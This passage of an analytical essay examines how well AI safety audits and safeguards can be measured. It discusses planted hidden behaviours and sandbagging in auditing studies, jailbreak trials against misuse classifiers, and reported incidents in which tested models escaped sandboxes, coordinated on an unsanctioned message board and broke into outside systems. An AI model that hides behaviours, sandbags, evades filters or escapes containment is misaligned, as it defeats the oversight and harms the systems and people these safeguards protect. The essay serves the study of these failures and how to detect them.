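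But it can be easier to find out whether a process works than whether a model is safe. Many firms follow the same practice across many products, and ordinary faults are common enough to count, so researchers could compare firms that adopt the practice with similar firms that don't. No such comparison is possible for a single catastrophic failure of a single model. A good process also lowers the chance that a model is dangerous before any testing starts. If it halved the 10% in the example to 5%, a model that passed a test with 50% sensitivity would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous instead of 5.5%. But nobody has shown that any particular process halves the chance.

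### Testing the testers

The best response to the maxim is to measure a test's sensitivity on cases where the answer is known. Geer did this when he ran old viruses against a security product. Aerospace engineers do something similar when they test parts in wind tunnels before a launch. Some AI safety researchers have similarly proposed "testbeds", which are problems that resemble the real one but are much easier to grade. For example, one team trains a fault into a model, and a second team tests its methods by trying to find the fault without being told what it is.

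*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored in training. That is a good result, but it covers only one fault, and human teams cannot repeat the search once they know the answer. So Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it, and set an AI agent to investigate them. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

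The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which had another AI model write varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. If these figures were sensitivities in the earlier example, a pass would lower the chance of danger from 10% to 7.0% or 4.7%. They are not exactly sensitivities, because the agent's task differed from a safety evaluation. It was easier in that the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, but harder in that the agent had to name the behaviour, while a safety evaluation only has to raise an alarm.

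The averages combine very different results for different faults. In 64 runs with conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare 60 times but a habit of deferring to mistaken users only 17 times. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program called Petri, it found the deference 41 times but the concern for animals only 37 times, apparently because it relied too much on the transcripts and explored less. Evaluators therefore need a separate figure for an audit's sensitivity to each kind of fault, just as the rule of three gives a separate bound for each kind of attack.

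AuditBench has no harmless models in its main comparison, so it can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues included some in a game where one team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were harmless but had odd habits. After 160 person-hours, the other team had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it caught the second sandbagger but still got only two of the five right, slightly fewer than coin flips would get on average. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that a game with one team and so few models can't give reliable rates, but it shows that a team can look hard, with good tools, and still do badly.

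Geer warns that, as a rule of thumb, one cannot improve sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at the same time, so making auditors more suspicious to raise sensitivity is likely to produce more false alarms. An experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) illustrates this. When the instructions forbade a model to deny having a goal, a blind auditor rarely concluded that a model with no planted behaviour was clean. The auditor usually settled on a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

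*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a better outcome. In a test of the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model, a human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had been given a tendency to sabotage the company, and accused neither of the two harmless ones. With so few models, this is weak statistical evidence. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear two out of two about as often. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of saboteurs, an audit would have to catch 29 out of 29. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so the paper's conclusion covers only overt sabotage.

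### From planted faults to natural ones

All of these exercises use faults planted on purpose, whereas the faults that developers worry about most would arise by accident during training. Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted faults may be easier to find, because such narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a natural fault might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted sandbagging may be harder to find in one respect, because a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write them down while working through a problem, and a model trained directly to underperform has no need to. But they add that a natural sandbagger might instead adapt to the auditors' methods and resist them. So nobody knows whether the published success rates are too high or too low for natural faults. The main results in both studies also come from a single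 underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is much weaker than the models companies now release.

Planted faults also have the usual limit of stress tests, which cover only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of. Using many kinds of fault and several ways of planting them reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Evaluators could supplement planted faults with natural ones found by other means. If a second team examines a model independently and finds ten real faults, six of which the original tests had caught, the sensitivity of those tests was roughly 60%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The estimate will be too high if some faults are hard for both teams to see, which is likely when they use similar methods. But it is based on faults that arose naturally in the model the developer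 means to release. The minor misbehaviour that METR noted in Claude Opus 4.6 is evidence of this kind, but evaluators can't calculate a rate from a few missed faults without knowing how many the original tests caught.

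## Whether safeguards on AI systems prevent harm

A safeguard is a precaution meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a test environment with no connection to the internet. Developers can often measure how a safeguard changes a test score, but whether it prevents harm is harder to find out, because that also depends on how many people are trying to do harm and what they could do without the AI.

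### Removing dangerous training data

The clearest measurements come from building the same model with and without the safeguard. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model anyone can download and run. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

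The version without the cuts is essential to the comparison. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so anyone comparing only the two releases would have seen hacking ability more than double and might have concluded that the safeguard failed.

The measured effect may still be partly luck. Moonshot also tested a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which solved 85.7%. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. The test may be larger, but if it isn't, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the cuts. If exactly two tasks came out differently by chance, there is a one in four chance that both differences would go against the released version.

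The effect on harm is even less certain. Someone who wants a free model for hacking can download DeepSeek's, which did better on Moonshot's own test. Removing the data prevents an attack only if the attacker would have succeeded using Kimi with the data left in and fails with everything else available. Moonshot's stated aim is only to keep downloadable models from extending what AI can do in hacking, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier welcomes the comparison but notes that 81% is still a high score and that outsiders cannot check an in-house test.

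### Filtering misuse

Anthropic has more extensively tested its misuse filters, which are AI classifiers that scan conversations and block those that turn to subjects such as chemical or biological weapons. The main threat to these filters is people who write jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

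Unlike a fixed set of prompts, people can adapt to the filters. Anthropic therefore invited outside experts to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

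In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two results could differ by chance even if the filters in both trials were equally good. By the rule of three, no successes among 183 participants is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per participant. In the public trial, one in 339 participants, or about 0.3%, found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 would find none about 58% of the time. The filters probably were not equally good, since the prototype was stricter and refused too many harmless requests. The public trial also gave participants instant feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would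 not have.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters and counts attempts as well as failures. It defines a serious weakness as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
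| New design | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The production version looks nearly four times as strong as the previous design, but this estimate is based on only one failure. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain.

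A rate per attempt also describes only the people who made the attempts. Nobody in the organised trial of the two-stage version found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the trial did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found one for the production version.

These trials measure how well the safeguards work against paid attackers, so they don't show how often attacks occur in ordinary use. In a month of real traffic, the production version flagged 0.05% of requests, but a flagged request may come from a would-be poisoner or a chemistry student. Someone who gets a forbidden answer must still act on it successfully to cause harm.

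### Why a baseline is needed

A filter can prevent only the harm that the AI would have added. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without misuse filters, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

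If a third group had an AI with a perfect filter, the filter would at best put its members in the same position as the internet group, so about 6.6% of them would finish. That is no lower than the 5.2% in the group with unfiltered AI, so the completion rate would not show any benefit from the filter, however well it blocked forbidden answers. A developer who released a filtered model and then saw few novices succeed would have no reason to credit the filter, because few succeed without it.

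This doesn't show that such filters are useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

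If AI really doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and a filter removed the whole gain, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. They would also have to repeat the trial as models improve, since the models of mid-2025 are much weaker than those of late 2026. These trials would be expensive but possible, and they would measure something much closer to harm than a count of jailbreaks does.

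### Test environments that were not isolated

One widely used safeguard is to test models' hacking abilities in environments that developers assume the models can't escape. Evidence about this safeguard has come from actual failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the models acted autonomously. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

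Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The long period without a known break-in before these incidents was weak evidence that the environments were secure. Earlier models were much worse at hacking, so the environments had rarely faced a serious attempt.

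The break-ins prove that escapes happen and show some of the mistakes that allow them. To estimate how often they happen, a developer also has to know how many tests ran without an escape. The estimate is more useful if it separates how often an environment has a way out from how often a model uses a way out when there is one. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 past test environments, finds that ten had an accidental connection to the internet, and learns from the logs that models exploited it in four. About 1% of the environments were faulty, and models exploited about 40% of the faults. Better checks on the environments should lower the first figure and better training of the models should lower the second, so the developer can tell which improvement is working.

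These failures are often connected, so counting them requires care. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of one event, and treating them as 700 independent failures would greatly exaggerate how much we can learn from them. If a single misconfiguration caused all four of Anthropic's incidents, they count as one failure of isolation and four failures of model restraint.

The estimates will also go out of date. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. A rate measured on this year's models may therefore be too low for next year's.

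### Delaying a model

Some safeguards produce nothing that can be counted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

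In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. An effect this small is plausible because the delay does not stop Anthropic's rivals, and the company's own smaller-scale research continues.

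However, nobody can ever check the estimate directly, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. Critics can only test the model's assumptions, such as how far Anthropic is ahead of other companies and how much its progress depends on starting each big training run promptly. The forecasters are also not neutral about the policy. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. His views are no reason to dismiss the estimate, but people who disagree with him should want to see how much it changes under their own assumptions.

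The delay also had purposes other than postponing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could measure how well it served some of them by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal its model weights before and after the six weeks. If the extra work made theft much harder, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

### When one failure is too many

Geer's 2010 advice to aim for a small number of failures cannot apply where a single failure would be a catastrophe. Engineers who build aircraft controls have long faced this difficulty. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, consider software that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average such software would run for about 10¹⁰ hours before failing. If engineers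 run *n* copies at once and wait for the first failure, the expected time is

10¹⁰/*n* hours.

That is over a million years with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate.

Fixing bugs as they are found does not help enough. Butler and Finelli take data from an experiment in which six programs became more reliable as programmers removed bugs, and extend the trend until the programs are reliable enough. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

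They find an exception for systems that work slowly but are quick to test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Misuse filters are somewhat like this, because a computer can send them attacks day and night. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in a billion attempts would take about three billion attempts without a failure. That is about 15,000 times as many as in the trial of Anthropic's production version, though automation might make it feasible. It would be harder to make the automated attacks as inventive as a determined person's.

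Most catastrophic risks do not allow such repetition. Even a much looser target, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm. Butler and Finelli quote the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, who wrote that even if a system had reached an extremely high reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". Littlewood's point is very close to Geer's law. His paper *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

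### Substitutes for counting catastrophes

One substitute for testing a whole defence is to test its parts separately and multiply their failure rates. If an attack has to get past three safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000, and the safeguards fail independently, one attack in a billion gets through. Testers can confirm a rate of one in 1,000 with a few thousand attempts, so this method seems to avoid the impossibly long tests needed to confirm a rate of one in a billion directly.

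This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one attack in 100,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, the combined failure rate is at least 10,000 times higher than calculated. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such extreme levels, and that experiments with separately written versions of the same program give reason to doubt it. Developers can at least look for variety in their safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that two filters' mistakes were less similar when the filters were of different kinds. But they used about 7,000 recorded exchanges, far too few to expose a weakness that appears once in 100,000.

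Tests of individual parts can also miss faults in how the parts fit together. In Anthropic's expert trial, one participant seemed at first to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software. The software kept delivering text briefly after the filter had correctly flagged it, so an attacker would still have received the text.

Another substitute is to measure earlier steps on the way to harm, which happen more often than the harm itself. In the trial with novices, only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. A safeguard that removed this advantage would have a visible effect, but it is less clear whether it would prevent any harm, because in this trial the advantage in the early steps did not lead to more people finishing.

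A few near misses barely improve an estimate of catastrophic risk, even though they are closer to catastrophe. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records a case in which Moonshot's earlier model used a configuration flaw to escape a test environment and reach the internet, without causing direct harm. Suppose a developer has seen five such escapes in 10,000 tests, and no catastrophe. The rule of three, applied to all 10,000 tests, puts an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of catastrophe per test. The five harmless escapes put an upper limit of 45% on the chance that an escape turns catastrophic. Multiplying that by the 0.05% escape rate gives about 0.02% per test, and allowing for uncertainty in the escape rate removes even that small gain.

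Near misses are much more useful for finding out whether a safeguard helps. If the developer redesigns the test environment and sees no escapes in the next 10,000 tests, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of that at the old rate was less than 1%. If any remaining escapes are no more dangerous than the earlier ones, the redesign has also made a catastrophe less likely, even though nobody knows how likely it was before. But a redesign that prevents accidental escapes through a careless configuration may not stop a model that is trying hard to get out, and that kind of escape would probably be the most dangerous.
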